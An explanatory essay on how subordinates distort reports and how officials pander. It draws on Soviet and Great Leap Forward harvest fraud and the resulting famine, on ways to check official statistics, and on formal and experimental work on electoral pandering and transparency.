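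The authorities seldom punished this fraud. Four out of five party cases ended in a transfer or something milder, and Harrison found no link between the penalty and the size of the fraud. This was partly because experienced managers were scarce and their superiors often shared the guilt. Harrison adds that punishing fraud could expose a mistake in the plan, which the leadership might not want to admit.

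The courts punished false reporting harshly only in short campaigns. They convicted 242 of the 249 people prosecuted between October 1946 and January 1947, and sentenced four to death. Even this was a small effort for a country of 200 million people. A manager who saw others get away with lying could reasonably ignore the danger. Harrison thinks that managers copied one another, which would explain why fraud came in waves.

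The last wave of inflated reports began in December 1958, when the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, launched a campaign to match American meat consumption by 1965, which meant raising deliveries from 8 million tons to more than 20 million. Aleksei Larionov, the party chief of Riazan province, made promises that Khrushchev praised in public, and other provinces followed. Officials slaughtered livestock, including horses, counted the same meat repeatedly as it moved between provinces, and reported future deliveries as already made. Larionov shot himself before the fraud became a public scandal in January 1961.

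Harrison argues that honesty might have been worse here, because Larionov could have come closer to his target only by slaughtering more animals, leaving consumers with even less meat later. The damage from a false report depends on what superiors do with it. In China at the same time, the state used false reports to decide how much grain to take from the people who grew it.

### Sputniks in the fields

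Mao Zedong announced in November 1957 that China would overtake Britain in fifteen years. He launched the Great Leap Forward in 1958 to achieve this by moving peasants into large communes and labor into industry. According to *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016), about 41 million people, a fifth of the agricultural workforce, left farming between 1957 and 1958. Mao had first pressured Zhou Enlai and Chen Yun, who ran economic planning and favored a slower pace, into confessing mistakes. The cautious party leader of Henan province lost his post, while Ke Qingshi, an enthusiast, rose to the Politburo.

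On 8 June 1958, village officials in Henan claimed a record wheat harvest of 2,015 *jin* per *mu*, or about 15 tons per hectare. The average Chinese field produced about 1.6 tons of grain per hectare that year, according to figures corrected later. Other places quickly claimed more, and by late September Qinghai province held the wheat record with a claim of about 64 tons per hectare. The record claim for rice reached 60,437 *jin* per *mu* in Guangdong, or about 45 kilograms per square meter. People called making such claims "launching sputniks", after the Soviet satellite.

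An official who claimed only an ordinary harvest now looked like a doubter. Officials had usually under-reported to avoid a higher target the next year, but seeming to oppose Mao was now a bigger worry. Fan and colleagues compare the harvests that 22 provinces reported for 1958 with later estimates. Every province exaggerated, by amounts ranging from 13 percent in Jilin to 308 percent in Shandong. Together they reported about 417 million tons, compared with an estimated 186 million.

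The leaders in Beijing knew that the reports were too high. In November 1958 the vice premier for agriculture, Tan Zhenlin, sent Mao a national estimate that allowed for exaggeration. He put the harvest at 425 million tons and guaranteed at least 375 million. Later recalculation put the harvest at 200 million.

In Prendergast's theory of yes-men, the boss understands why his subordinates slant their reports, so his decisions aren't wrong on average. Fan and colleagues suggest that Mao's own wishful thinking kept him from making a large enough correction. But even a correction that was right on average would have been wrong for particular provinces, because they exaggerated by such different amounts. If Beijing had halved every report, it would have been almost exactly right about Sichuan, but it would have estimated Shandong's harvest at twice its real size and Jilin's at a little over half.

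Beijing had few ways to check the reports. The state had closed private grain markets, so rising prices could not reveal a shortage. Newspapers celebrated the records, and local officials staged what visiting leaders saw. Statistical offices answered to local party leaders. Xue Muqiao, who headed the national bureau, advised provincial directors to report whatever pleased those leaders but to keep the real figures in case the central government asked for them.

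### From false reports to empty granaries

The state bought grain from the peasants at prices it set, and used it to feed the cities, pay for imported machinery and build up reserves. From 1955 to 1957, each farm had a fixed quota based on its normal yield. In 1958 the government began basing quotas on estimates of the coming harvest, so an exaggerated estimate could raise the amount the state took.

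Suppose a county harvests 100 tons and its leaders report 200. If the state takes 30 percent of the reported harvest, it takes 60 tons and leaves 40, when an honest report would have left 70. The leaders win praise for the inflated figure, and the villagers have less to eat. Complaining that the county can't deliver may not help, because officials who know how the ratchet works expect farmers to hide part of the crop and could easily mistake a real shortage for concealment. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) cites earlier research reporting that officials in China sometimes ran violent campaigns to find hidden grain.

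Bernstein's *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* (2006) shows that in late 1958 Mao strongly condemned the overwork and hunger that the Leap had caused, and recognized that political pressure on officials was a major reason for them. He demanded improvements but wouldn't give up the Leap. In July 1959, at a party meeting in Lushan, the defense minister Peng Dehuai wrote him a letter criticizing his radicalism and the false harvest reports. Although the letter didn't mention famine, Mao purged Peng, then revived the Leap and began a very harsh campaign against "rightists". Local officials learned that they could be punished for questioning the reported harvests.

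Grain output fell by 15 percent in 1959, but the amount the state collected rose by at least 10 percent. Net grain exports reached 4.16 million tons, the highest of the 1950s and 1960s. Because Mao and his colleagues expected a surplus, they also cut the area sown with grain by about a tenth.

The following year was the worst. In Xinyang, a prefecture of Henan, at least a million people died between October 1959 and April 1960. Local leaders hid the deaths and stopped refugees from leaving. Fan and colleagues write that Mao heard about Xinyang only in October 1960. He then sent colleagues around the country to investigate and asked his bodyguards to visit their home villages and report back. In 1961 China imported 5.8 million tons of grain, and the government sent millions of workers back to the countryside.

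### Careers, quotas or ignorance

Many writers blame the ambition of provincial leaders. Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, compared provinces led by full members of the party's Central Committee with those led by alternate members, who had more to gain from promotion. They measured how much more grain than usual each province handed over. The excess was about 3 percent higher under alternate members, which they linked to 1.11 more deaths per thousand people. They estimated that political rank explained about 17 percent of the excess death rate.

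These numbers are no longer reliable. The editors of the American Political Science Review, in an *Expression of Concern* (2023), warned that the article may contain errors that make its core findings unreliable, and the original data are no longer available. Kung (2014), in *The Emperor Strikes Back*, compared leaders ranked close to the line between full and alternate membership, who should have been similar in other ways. He again concluded that membership status affected how much grain a province handed over. This supports the idea that career incentives mattered, but it doesn't make the earlier estimates reliable.

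Meng and colleagues explain the famine by the way the state set its quotas. They calculate that after the state took its share of the 1959 harvest, rural people still had an average of about 2,300 calories a day each, nearly three times the 804 they think people needed to survive. Some places must therefore have had far less than others. Death rates during the famine were higher in provinces that produced more food per person.

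Quotas could cause starvation in regions that grew more food if they took a larger share from those regions and didn't fall when the harvest did. For example, planners might expect a rich region to grow 300 kilograms of grain per person and a poor one to grow 200. If they leave 190 kilograms per person in each, about what Meng and colleagues think people needed for heavy work, they take 110 from the rich region and 10 from the poor one. If both harvests then fall by 40 percent and the quotas stay the same, the rich region keeps 70 kilograms per person and the poor one 110. People need about 82 kilograms to survive, so they starve in the rich region even though it grew more food.

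Meng and colleagues estimate that basing quotas on past harvests explains 32 to 43 percent of famine deaths. Such quotas would be too high after any sudden fall in the harvest, even if nobody lied. Meng's team also rebuilt the harvest figures from weather and land quality, so that false reports couldn't explain their findings.

Fan and colleagues reply that the system was not always so rigid. After the floods of 1954, the government cut Hubei province's quota from 1.95 million to 1.5 million tons and sent it extra grain. But a flood is hard to hide, and no official has to take the blame for it. Both explanations can be partly right if planners could adjust quotas for a disaster they knew about, but not for a bad harvest that officials had reported as a record.

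Fan and colleagues inferred who knew about the famine from what each level of government did with its grain. Beijing decided how much each province sent out, and from 1958 provincial leaders decided how much to return to hungry villages. In 1954, Beijing took about 28 tons less from a province for every 100 tons its harvest fell below its earlier average. It made no significant reduction in 1959 or 1960, then took about 12 tons less in 1961. For the same shortfall, provincial leaders returned about 15 tons more to their villages in 1959 and 11 tons more in 1960. They seem to have known about the shortage and quietly used the grain they controlled to relieve it, while still reporting good harvests.

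The weak point is the assumption that Beijing would have sent help if it had known. Leaders who knew but cared more about feeding cities and exporting grain would have behaved much the same way. Fan and colleagues think this unlikely, because peasants were the base of Mao's support and the famine weakened his position in the party. But they acknowledge that a few local officials reported grain shortages in 1959. Beijing told them to solve the problem themselves, and a few months later the officials reported that it was under control.

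*Re-examining the History of the Great Famine in China through Documentary Evidence* (Zhou, 2016) uses state archives to argue that the Leap's failure was soon evident and that people deliberately ignored it. Together with Bernstein's evidence about 1958, this makes it hard to believe that Mao didn't know people were starving, though he may have badly underestimated how many. Even if he didn't know, he would have been partly responsible for his ignorance, because he had just punished critics at Lushan.

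Local leaders also had choices. In *Agency and Famine in China's Sichuan Province, 1958–1962*, a study of the counties of one of the worst-hit provinces, Bramall (2011) found that weather played only a minor part and that the central leadership's zealotry contributed significantly to the deaths. But he rejects the view that Mao and the party leadership bear all the responsibility.

### How many died

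Estimates of the famine's death toll differ by tens of millions. Meng and colleagues cite Ansley Coale for 16.5 million, Judith Banister for 30 million and Frank Dikötter for 45 million. Fan and colleagues' yearly figures add up to about 17 million, including 10.1 million in 1960. The Association for Asian Studies' *China's Great Leap Forward* uses 30 million, about one Chinese person in twenty. Merchants and Mechanics' *The Holodomor and Mao's Famine* (2017), an essay based partly on books by Dikötter and the journalist Yang Jisheng, gives about 36 million.

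Estimates differ partly because researchers count "excess" deaths, meaning deaths above the number they would expect in normal times, and the total depends on what they consider normal. In a country of about 650 million people, lowering the normal death rate by one per thousand adds about 2 million excess deaths over three years. Researchers also disagree about how many deaths local officials never recorded. Some officials hid deaths to protect their careers, so Beijing also lacked accurate figures in 1960. Dikötter (2010), in *Mao's Great Leap to Famine*, accuses the party of still covering up the disaster, usually by blaming the weather.

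### Checking official figures today

In 1956 the economist Alec Nove suggested that false reports needn't distort growth figures if officials exaggerate by the same percentage every year. Suppose real output rises from 100 to 105. If officials add 20 percent each year, they report 120 and then 126, so reported growth is still 5 percent. But if they add 20 percent in the first year and 25 percent in the second, reported growth is over 9 percent. The waves of fraud that Harrison describes show that the amount of Soviet cheating varied over time. He doubts that this distorted long-run growth rates much, but figures for particular years may be wrong.

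Researchers can now compare official figures with evidence that governments don't produce. Luis Martinez's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022) uses satellite measurements of light at night, which usually increases as an economy grows. If, for example, 10 percent more light goes with 3 percent more reported output in democracies but 4 percent more in dictatorships, the dictatorships are probably exaggerating. Martinez estimated that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 percent, so a true rate of 5 percent would be reported as 6.75 percent.

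Economies of the same size can produce different amounts of light, so a gap between reported output and night lights in one country is weak evidence of inflated figures. Martinez's evidence is stronger because the gap was larger where governments had more reason to exaggerate, and it remained after he accounted for many other differences between countries. Night lights can help detect a general tendency to inflate figures, but they are too imprecise to correct one country's figures for a single year.

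Jeremy Wallace's *Juking the Stats?* (2016) looked for the same behavior in Chinese provinces. Superiors watch local growth figures closely but pay less attention to electricity use, which normally rises with output. Wallace found that reported growth exceeded growth in electricity use by a wider margin in years when provincial leadership changed, which is when a good figure is most useful. A shift from steel mills to offices would also make output grow faster than electricity use, but there is no obvious reason for such shifts to be more common in those years.

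Another approach is to take measurement away from the people being judged. Chinese local officials once supplied the air pollution readings that their superiors used to assess them. The government then introduced automatic monitors. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (2022), by Michael Greenstone, Guojun He, Ruixue Jia and Tong Liu, compares readings just before and after cities made the change. Reported levels of PM10 (small airborne particles) immediately rose by 35 percent and stayed higher. If the automatic readings were correct, the earlier reports had shown only about three-quarters of the pollution.

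Online searches for face masks and air filters increased after the automation of air monitoring, which suggests that residents had been protecting themselves too little because they trusted the old readings. Automation works best for things an instrument can record without help, such as particles in the air, and can't be used to judge whether a new apartment block is fit to live in. Officials also still have an incentive to cheat, so they may try to interfere with the monitor or clean only the streets around it.

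## Pandering by elected officials

Local leaders in the Great Leap Forward falsified harvest reports to please superiors who could ruin them. An elected official usually risks only her job, but because she makes the decisions, she can please people by changing them. In 1950 Earl Warren, the Republican governor of California and a future chief justice of the United States, faced a hard reelection campaign against James Roosevelt, who made Communist influence in the state an issue. Warren proposed the Levering Act, which required every state employee to swear that he or she was not a Communist, though seven months earlier he had denounced a plan to make University of California professors take a loyalty oath. Snyder (2011), in an article for Stanford's business school, reports that polls showed that a frightened public favored anti-Communist laws. Warren's later writings show that he knew the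 act violated the spirit of the First Amendment and would probably do little good.

Warren's account is imperfect evidence, since a former chief justice would rather remember seeing through the act than believing in it. The Korean War, which also began in 1950, may have sincerely changed his mind. But if his account is right, he pandered, and the voters gained nothing from it. Two formal models explain why sensible voters might still reward an official for pandering.

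### When voters doubt an official's aims

Maskin and Tirole's model has two periods, with one decision in each. Voters think the popular action is right with probability p, which is more than half. The official knows which action is right. With probability π she is *congruent*, meaning she wants what the voters would want if they knew what she knows. Otherwise she always wants the opposite, perhaps because an interest group will reward her for it. After the first decision, voters either keep her or replace her with a challenger who has the same chance of being congruent. There is no election after the second decision, so whoever is in office then does as she likes.

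The official gains G from taking the action she prefers and R from being in office, through perks, prestige or influence. A second term brings both. If she values a payoff next period at β times the same payoff today, a second term is worth δ = β(G + R)/G times as much to her as taking her preferred action now. The ratio δ is her *office motive*. When it is above 1, she would rather give up her preferred action now than lose her job.

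Suppose p is 0.6, π is 0.7, and voters can't learn before the election whether the first decision was right. If δ is below 1, every official does what she prefers. Congruent officials take the popular action six times in ten and the others four times in ten. A popular choice therefore raises the chance that an official is congruent from 70 to 78 percent, and an unpopular one lowers it to 61 percent. Voters keep officials who make popular choices and dismiss the rest, even though 61 percent of those they dismiss were right.

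An official with δ above 1 can foresee this, so she takes the popular action whatever she knows. Since every official does the same, voters learn nothing about her, and they keep her because a challenger would be no better. To work out what voters would think of an official who did otherwise, Maskin and Tirole suppose that a few officials care little about office. Only those officials ever take the unpopular action, and just 61 percent of them are congruent. Voters would therefore still prefer a challenger, so no official who wants to keep her job takes the unpopular action.

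In this model, voters who decide everything by direct vote get 2p of the two decisions right on average, or 1.2 in the example. An official who never faces reelection gets 2π right, or 1.4. An elected official who panders gets p + π right, or 1.3, because she follows public opinion in her first term and her own wishes in her second. Her result is always the average of the other two, so one of those two arrangements always does better than electing her.

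Elections look better when δ is below 1. The expected number of right decisions is then π[1 + π + 2p(1 − π)], or 1.44. The first decision is as good as an unaccountable official's, and the election improves the odds that a congruent official makes the second. A direct vote would beat this only if p were above about 0.75. When p is slightly higher than π, voters do best by electing an official and, if she makes an unpopular choice, dismissing her and settling the next question by referendum. If p is 0.74, this yields about 1.52 right decisions, compared with 1.50 if they replaced her with another official and 1.48 if they voted on both questions themselves.

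Voters could in theory stop even an ambitious official from pandering by reelecting her only some of the time after a popular choice. If δ is 2 and they decide by tossing a coin, a popular choice gives her an even chance of a term worth 2. That has an expected value of 1, exactly what she gains by following her own preference. But voters can't be trusted to toss the coin. If she acts on her own judgment and makes a popular choice, they think better of her than of a challenger and want to reelect her for certain.

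The strength of the office motive also depends on the decision. If β is 0.9 and an official values being in office as much as her part in one ordinary decision, δ is 1.8 and she panders. If the decision is whether to go to war, and she cares three times as much about her part in it, δ falls to 0.6 and she does what she thinks best. Maskin and Tirole conclude that elected officials should make the most important decisions and unaccountable officials should make more of the technical ones, though voters may do better still by deciding some important questions themselves.

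### When results arrive before the election

Voters who find out in time whether a decision was right will keep an official who was right and dismiss one who was wrong. Officials can behave in three ways, depending on the probability f that voters find out.

Every official may still take the popular action if δ(1 − 2f) is above 1, which for an official with δ at 1.8 means f below about 0.22. If δf is above 1, which for her means f above about 0.56, even an official whose aims oppose the voters' takes the right action, because she expects them to find out. Maskin and Tirole call this *forward-looking pandering*, since she is pleasing future voters, who will know more than present ones. With slower feedback there can also be *partial pandering*, in which congruent officials act on what they know. The others do what they want, except that when the popular action is right they sometimes take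 it to look congruent, a third of the time in the example.

The table gives the expected number of right decisions out of two when p is 0.6 and π is 0.7.

| Who decides | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| Voters, by direct vote | 1.20 |
| An official who never faces reelection | 1.40 |
| An elected official, δ = 1.8, no feedback | 1.30 |
| An elected official, δ below 1, no feedback | 1.44 |
| An elected official, δ = 1.8, f = 0.4 | 1.53 |
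| An elected official, δ = 1.8, f = 0.6 | 1.70 |

Quick feedback makes every official behave well in the first period, so voters can't tell them apart, and three in ten officials choose wrongly once they no longer need votes. This result also depends on the model ending after two periods. If new officials kept coming forward, voters would prefer a newcomer who still faces an election to an incumbent in her last term. Maskin and Tirole find that even quick feedback would then produce only partial pandering.

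Expectations can matter as much as feedback. When δ is 4 and f is 0.3, the same voters and officials could end up with either forward-looking pandering or everyone taking the popular action, depending on what they expect of one another. Feedback may also improve the pool of candidates by making office more attractive to people who want to do what is right and less attractive to those who don't.

### The cost of finding out

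An official rarely knows the right answer without effort. Suppose investigating takes effort c. The information is useful only when it favors the unpopular action, so an official who never faces reelection will investigate if c is less than (1 − p)G. A congruent official who faces reelection could also lose a second term, and the effort of investigating again reduces what that term is worth to her today. She will investigate now only if this reduced value is at most G − c/(1 − p). If p is 0.6 and c is a tenth of G, the limit is 0.75G. An official whose reduced value is 0.8G wouldn't pander if information took no effort to get, but she won't make that effort to learn something that could lose her the election. She can then take the popular action and truthfully say she knew of nothing against it.

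The official may still pay for opinion polls to learn which action is popular. Maskin and Tirole treat that spending as waste, but they acknowledge that their model probably exaggerates the case against elections on this point, because it assumes that learning what the public thinks never helps an official learn what is right.

They also consider binding campaign promises. If candidates will promise anything to win, the second term is as bad as the first, because officials pander in both. If candidates promise only what they want to do, voters can learn by comparing their promises. With π at 0.7, about seven in ten candidates in a large field will promise the right action, so the more common promise is almost always the right one, and voters can choose a candidate who made it. This works less well with only two candidates.

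### When voters doubt an official's competence

Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts published the other main model in 2001. In it, officials try to show that they are well informed, whereas in Maskin and Tirole's model they try to show that they share the voters' aims.

In an invented example, half of all officials are infallible and the others receive advice that is right 70 percent of the time. An official gains 1 from each right decision in office, β is 0.9, and p is again 0.6. The challenger has a 50 percent chance of being infallible. If everyone is honest, infallible officials take the popular action 60 times in 100, and fallible officials take it 54 times because their advice is sometimes wrong. A popular choice therefore raises the probability that an official is infallible from 0.50 to 0.53, and an unpopular one lowers it to 0.47. If voters learn the outcome,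 a right decision raises the probability to 0.59 and a wrong one lowers it to zero.

These small changes decide a close election. Voters keep an official who made a popular choice unless events prove her wrong, but they keep one who made an unpopular choice only if events prove her right. Shotts and Scott Ashworth called this an "asymmetric burden of proof" in a later model, which Snyder describes.

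In Maskin and Tirole's model, an official who values a second term at less than one right decision never panders, but a fallible official might. Suppose her advice favors the unpopular action, which has a 61 percent chance of being right after allowing for the public's view, against 39 percent for the popular one. Following her advice then gains her only 0.22 of a right decision on average. A second term is worth 0.63 of a right decision to her, because she would be right 70 percent of the time and values the next period at nine-tenths of this one. She will therefore be honest only if voters have more than about a 54 percent chance of learning the outcome before they vote. An infallible official in the same position would never pander, because she would lose a whole right decision by doing so.

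Pandering has limits even when feedback is poor. If fallible officials always took the popular action, voters would know that anyone who took the unpopular one was infallible, and they would reelect her. In the example's equilibrium, fallible officials ignore about 13 percent of the advice that favors the unpopular action. Voters then can't infer anything about ability from either choice, so those who haven't learned the outcome have no reason to prefer either the incumbent or the challenger.

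An incumbent is tempted to pander only in a close race. If the challenger had a 30 percent chance of being infallible, voters would keep the incumbent after either choice unless events proved her wrong. If the challenger had a 65 percent chance, they would replace her whatever she did. In both cases she might as well use her best judgment. Devdariani (2022), *Agency Problems in Political Science*, extends the model to shocks that voters can't tell apart from the effects of policy, such as the sharp fall of Georgia's currency that began in 2014, for which voters blamed the government. In this version, officials who foresee a very large or very small shock don't pander. An official who foresees a moderately bad shock may take the popular action because it is her only chance of staying in office, and one who foresees a moderately good shock may take it to protect herself in case she is wrong.

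An official can also err in the opposite direction, choosing an unpopular action although her own information favors the popular one. Canes-Wrone, Herron and Shotts call this *fake leadership*. It can help her win re-election if voters are more likely to learn the results of the popular action. Suppose voters always learn the results of the popular action and never learn the results of the unpopular one, and the challenger has a 40 percent chance of being infallible. If a fallible official's advice favors the popular action and she follows it, there is a 22 percent chance that it will turn out wrong and she will lose the election. If she takes the unpopular action, voters will keep her as long as they expect officials to be honest. She will therefore take it if a second term is worth more than 2.5 right decisions to her. Voters would stop rewarding unpopular actions if every fallible official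 did this, so fake leadership can happen only some of the time.

One source of this uneven information is timing, as when a painful reform won't show results until long after the election. Another is voters' own attention. Devdariani finds that voters who choose which decisions to examine generally pay more attention to unpopular ones. This can cause pandering or make it worse, but it never causes fake leadership.

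In both models, one official makes the decision. *Individual accountability, collective decision-making* instead considers politicians who deliberate in private, where each may misrepresent her evidence to steer colleagues toward a popular policy. They gain less from this in larger groups, because they share responsibility for the result with more colleagues.

### Isn't this just responsiveness?

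Many people would say that an official who does what the public wants is doing her job. Political scientists call an official who follows her constituents' wishes a *delegate*, and one who uses her own judgment on their behalf a *trustee*. In the eighteenth century, American states and the French electors of the Estates General often instructed their representatives how to vote. George Clymer, who attended the Constitutional Convention of 1787, held that a representative should "think for and not with his constituents", and Maskin and Tirole agree with him. Griffin's *Policy Alternatives and Political Leadership* lists others' reasons for letting politicians lead: voters know little about policy, think in the short term and have no settled position on most issues.

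Separating what voters want from what they believe resolves part of this dispute. In *An Experimental Study of Electoral Incentives and Institutional Choice*, Woon (2014) imagines a government deciding between spending cuts and a stimulus. Voters favor the stimulus because they expect it to help the economy, but they would want the cuts if they knew what the government's experts knew. An official who chooses the stimulus when her own information favors the cuts fails voters by their own standards. But someone who opposes the death penalty on principle isn't making a prediction that an expert could correct. On such questions p is close to 1, and an official adds little by substituting her judgment for her constituents'.

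An official can also make the best use of what she knows by following the public. Suppose her advice is right only 55 percent of the time and p is 0.6. Even when her advice favors the unpopular action, the popular one has a 55 percent chance of being right, so she should take it. Voters also lose nothing when fear of losing office disciplines an official whose aims differ from theirs.

The argument for trustees is weaker when officials overrate their judgment. An official who is wrong can feel as certain as one who is right, and either can call the public ignorant. In Maskin and Tirole's model, officials always know the right action, and only their aims are in doubt. If an official has a 70 percent chance of sharing the public's aims (π = 0.7), one who never faces reelection is right 70 percent of the time. If her information were also right only 70 percent of the time, that figure would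 drop to 58 percent, slightly worse than a direct vote. A critic of pandering therefore has to show that officials know more than the public, and by how much.

### A known opponent or a doubtful ally

Officials pander to convince voters that they hold certain views, so an official whose views are already well known may have no reason to pander. Kartik and Van Weelden conclude in *Informative Cheap Talk in Elections* (2017) that voters may do better with a politician they know disagrees with them than with one who might agree. Their example is Richard Nixon's opening to China. Voters already knew that Nixon opposed communism, whereas a president with more moderate views might have avoided the trip for fear of seeming soft on it.

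Suppose voters think a hard line toward a rival is right six times in ten. A known hawk takes the hard line in all six of those cases and in one of the other four, so he is right nine times in ten. A president who may or may not share the voters' views always takes the hard line to protect his reputation, so he is right only six times in ten. The hawk does better because, though biased, he adjusts to the facts. In Maskin and Tirole's model, a known noncongruent official can't do better in this way, because without an election ahead of her she always takes the wrong action. For the result to hold, the biased official must sometimes agree with the voters, and the other candidate must care enough about reputation to distort her decisions badly.

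Kartik and Van Weelden use this to explain why some candidates admit to unpopular views when they could just as easily claim to agree with voters. In their model, candidates who share the voters' views always say so. Those who don't sometimes claim to agree and sometimes admit the truth, and voters are equally willing to elect a candidate who does either. The admission works as a promise not to pander, because a politician who has made it has no reputation for agreement to protect. John McCain, who called his campaign bus the "Straight Talk Express" in 2000, made this kind of appeal. The model could also explain why the charge of "flip-flopping" hurt John Kerry in 2004, even among voters who cared only about getting good policy.

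Campaigns that reveal something about candidates' preferences leave voters who start out very suspicious of politicians worse off, but help voters over a range of more moderate opinions. When most politicians probably don't share voters' preferences, voters expect little of an incumbent, so she has little reputation to lose. If some candidates admit during the campaign that they disagree with voters, voters think better of those who claim to agree, and those candidates then have more reason to pander once in office.

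Rogowski and Tucker found in 2016 that, other things being equal, voters support a candidate less when they are unsure of her ideology. Other research found no similar effect when voters were unsure what policies a candidate would enact. Kartik and Van Weelden take this as support for their theory, in which voters worry about the pandering that follows from doubts about a politician's values. Voters might also simply dislike candidates whose ideology is unclear.

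### Presidents and public opinion

The models predict that officials follow public opinion more closely when an election is near and the result is in doubt. Canes-Wrone and Shotts tested this in 2004 with 235 budget proposals that American presidents made between 1972 and 1999, on major issues covered by regular surveys of citizens' views on spending. Presidents seeking reelection followed opinion more closely as the election approached. They followed it less when their approval ratings were "significantly above or below average," as Canes-Wrone and Shotts put it in a passage quoted in Newswise's *Presidential Responsiveness in Election Year Politics*.

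The approval result is stronger evidence of pandering than the election-timing result. A president might move toward public opinion before an election because campaigning taught him what people need, but that would not explain why very popular and very unpopular presidents are both readier to defy the public than those with middling approval. This pattern would be expected if presidents in close races have the most to gain from pleasing the public. For unpopular presidents, causation could partly run the other way, since taking unpopular positions can lower a president's ratings.

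Canes-Wrone and Shotts also found that presidents were more responsive on issues familiar from everyday life. Voters may well have sensible views on such issues, so following them there does less harm than on technical questions. The study can't show how often presidents pandered, because nobody recorded which proposals a president privately thought were wrong. Proposing a budget also has smaller consequences than deciding one, and Congress sets the budget. The 235 proposals came from only six presidents, so a few unusual campaigns could have influenced the results.

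Presidents sometimes say they speak more honestly once they no longer need votes. Barack Obama said in 2014, in a remark quoted by Kartik and Van Weelden, that he was "just telling the truth now" because he would never face another election. But a politician at the end of his career also has reason to present his last decisions as more honest than his earlier ones.

### Voters and politicians in the laboratory

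Woon avoided the problem of private beliefs by giving subjects their information himself. He had 110 people, mostly students, play a version of Maskin and Tirole's game for 30 rounds, half the time as politicians and half as voters, with a new partner each round. The popular policy was right 60 percent of the time, and 80 percent of politicians were congruent. Voters saw the policy but not whether it was right. They earned 100 points if it was right and another 100 if they ended up with a congruent politician. Politicians earned either 25 points for getting their preferred policy and 175 for reelection, or 50 and 150. In the rounds that counted for payment, 100 points were worth a dollar.

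In theory, every politician should choose the popular policy, and voters should reelect all those who do and no others. In practice, voters reelected 87 percent of politicians who chose the popular policy and 55 percent of those who chose the unpopular one. Replacing a politician who chose the unpopular policy was worth only about five cents to voters because, given how politicians actually behaved, she still had about a 75 percent chance of being congruent, compared with 80 percent for a challenger. Some voters may also have been lenient because they would soon be politicians themselves.

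When congruent politicians knew that the popular policy was wrong, they chose it only 19 percent of the time. Those paid 50 and 150 points did better by being honest, earning an average of 134 points compared with 129 for pandering, because voters were so forgiving. Those paid 25 and 175 would have earned about 150 points by pandering and 123 by being honest, but they pandered no more than the others. A few subjects seemed to recognize the opportunity and use it. Overall, voters got the right policy about 76 percent of the time, compared with the 60 percent they would have gotten if everyone had pandered.

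Woon then asked subjects to choose the rules for a round that would pay them as voters, at five times the usual rate. They could keep elections (an average of 140 points in theory), give politicians two decisions with no election in between (160), or make both decisions themselves (120). About half chose to give up their power to remove politicians. The rest chose to keep elections or decide for themselves, although both should have paid less.

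Those who kept elections may have had good reason. They had just played 15 rounds as voters, facing politicians who mostly didn't pander. When politicians behaved that way, elections earned voters about 156 points, almost as many as the 160 expected from politicians who never faced reelection and followed their own interests. These voters also knew how elections worked but had only read about the other rules. Choosing to decide everything directly is harder to justify by points, but Woon suggests that some people may value control for its own sake or may not trust others to decide for them.

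Subjects behaved similarly when Woon presented the game as an economic problem, but not when he removed all context. Part of the honesty he saw may therefore have come from subjects' ideas about how someone in a certain role should act.

Students playing for a few dollars also differ from people who have spent years trying to win office. Elections may favor the minority who pander. If 19 percent of officials always pandered when the popular policy was wrong, and voters reelected panderers and other officials at the rates Woon observed, panderers would make up about 27 percent of the officials reelected in one such election.

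## Whether more transparency reduces pandering

In models of elections, voters usually get better decisions if they learn how the previous decision turned out. Transparency about the decision itself is a separate matter, because a principal may see an agent's choice, its result, or both. Prat (2004), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, showed that seeing the choice can leave the principal worse off.

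### Seeing the choice or seeing the result

Suppose a factory's buyer has to choose between a well-known supplier and a new one. One supplier's parts will last and the other's will fail. The owner thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the well-known supplier is the good one. Half of all buyers are able, and their research always finds the good supplier, while the others' research is no better than a coin toss. The buyer doesn't know which kind she is.

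Her research favors the new supplier. After allowing for the owner's view and her own possible incompetence, she gives the new supplier a 56 percent chance of being the good one. The owner would want her to choose it.

If the owner sees only which supplier the buyer chooses, she won't follow her research. Going against his expectation would lower her standing, as with the adviser who disagreed with her boss. Buyers who care about their reputations therefore all choose the well-known supplier, and they are right 70 percent of the time instead of the 75 percent they would reach by following their research. Prat adds that the owner can then no longer tell able buyers from the others.

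If the owner instead sees only whether the parts last and doesn't know who made them, the agent looks able when they last and incompetent when they fail, so she follows her research.

Often the owner has only some chance of learning how the parts turned out before he decides on her future. If he can also see which supplier she chose, that chance must be at least 71 percent to make her honest. If he can't see her choice, any chance is enough, because without a result he has nothing to judge her by. An owner who seldom learns results therefore does better not knowing which supplier she chose.

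While buyers are honest, their choices are evidence of their ability, so the owner will want to look at them and needs a rule that stops him. The rule isn't always worth having. If he thought the suppliers equally good, neither choice would make a buyer look more able, and watching would do no harm. If he were 90 percent sure that the well-known supplier was better, a buyer ought to choose it whatever her research found, so hiding her choice wouldn't improve it.

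Prat uses the theory to interpret a puzzling finding that mutual funds have outperformed pension funds. Investors in a mutual fund mostly watch its returns, but a company that hires a pension manager can often question him about particular shares, so he has more reason to buy shares that are easy to defend. The two kinds of fund differ in other ways too, so the finding is consistent with the theory but does not test it.

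### When news of results does harm

Justin Fox and Richard Van Weelden showed in 2012 that learning the results of an agent's decisions can also hurt the principal if one kind of mistake does much more harm than the other. In an invented example, a food inspector must recall or release suspicious batches, of which 10 percent are contaminated. Half of all inspectors are infallible. The others know that their tests are right only 70 percent of the time.

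When a fallible inspector's test finds contamination, there is a 79 percent chance that the batch is safe. If releasing a contaminated batch does ten times as much harm as a needless recall, the public would still want a recall. But if the inspector cares only about her reputation, she won't order one when the public will find out whether she was right, because she would probably be wrong.

If the public never learned the results, fallible inspectors would order some recalls, because if they never did, a recall would become a mark of ability. In one equilibrium, they order a recall after about three in ten positive tests and catch a fifth of the contaminated batches instead of none. If a needless recall counts as one unit of harm, the harm from 100 batches falls from 100 to about 87. If needless recalls and missed contaminated batches were equally harmful, the public would do better to learn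 the results.

### Commentary and attention

Voters often learn about results from journalists, who can be wrong. In the earlier example, half of all officials are infallible. For a fallible official, following advice that favors the unpopular action is worth 0.22 of a right decision, and a second term is worth 0.63. If her challenger has a 40 percent chance of being infallible and voters get no news, they would keep her after either choice, so she has no reason to pander.

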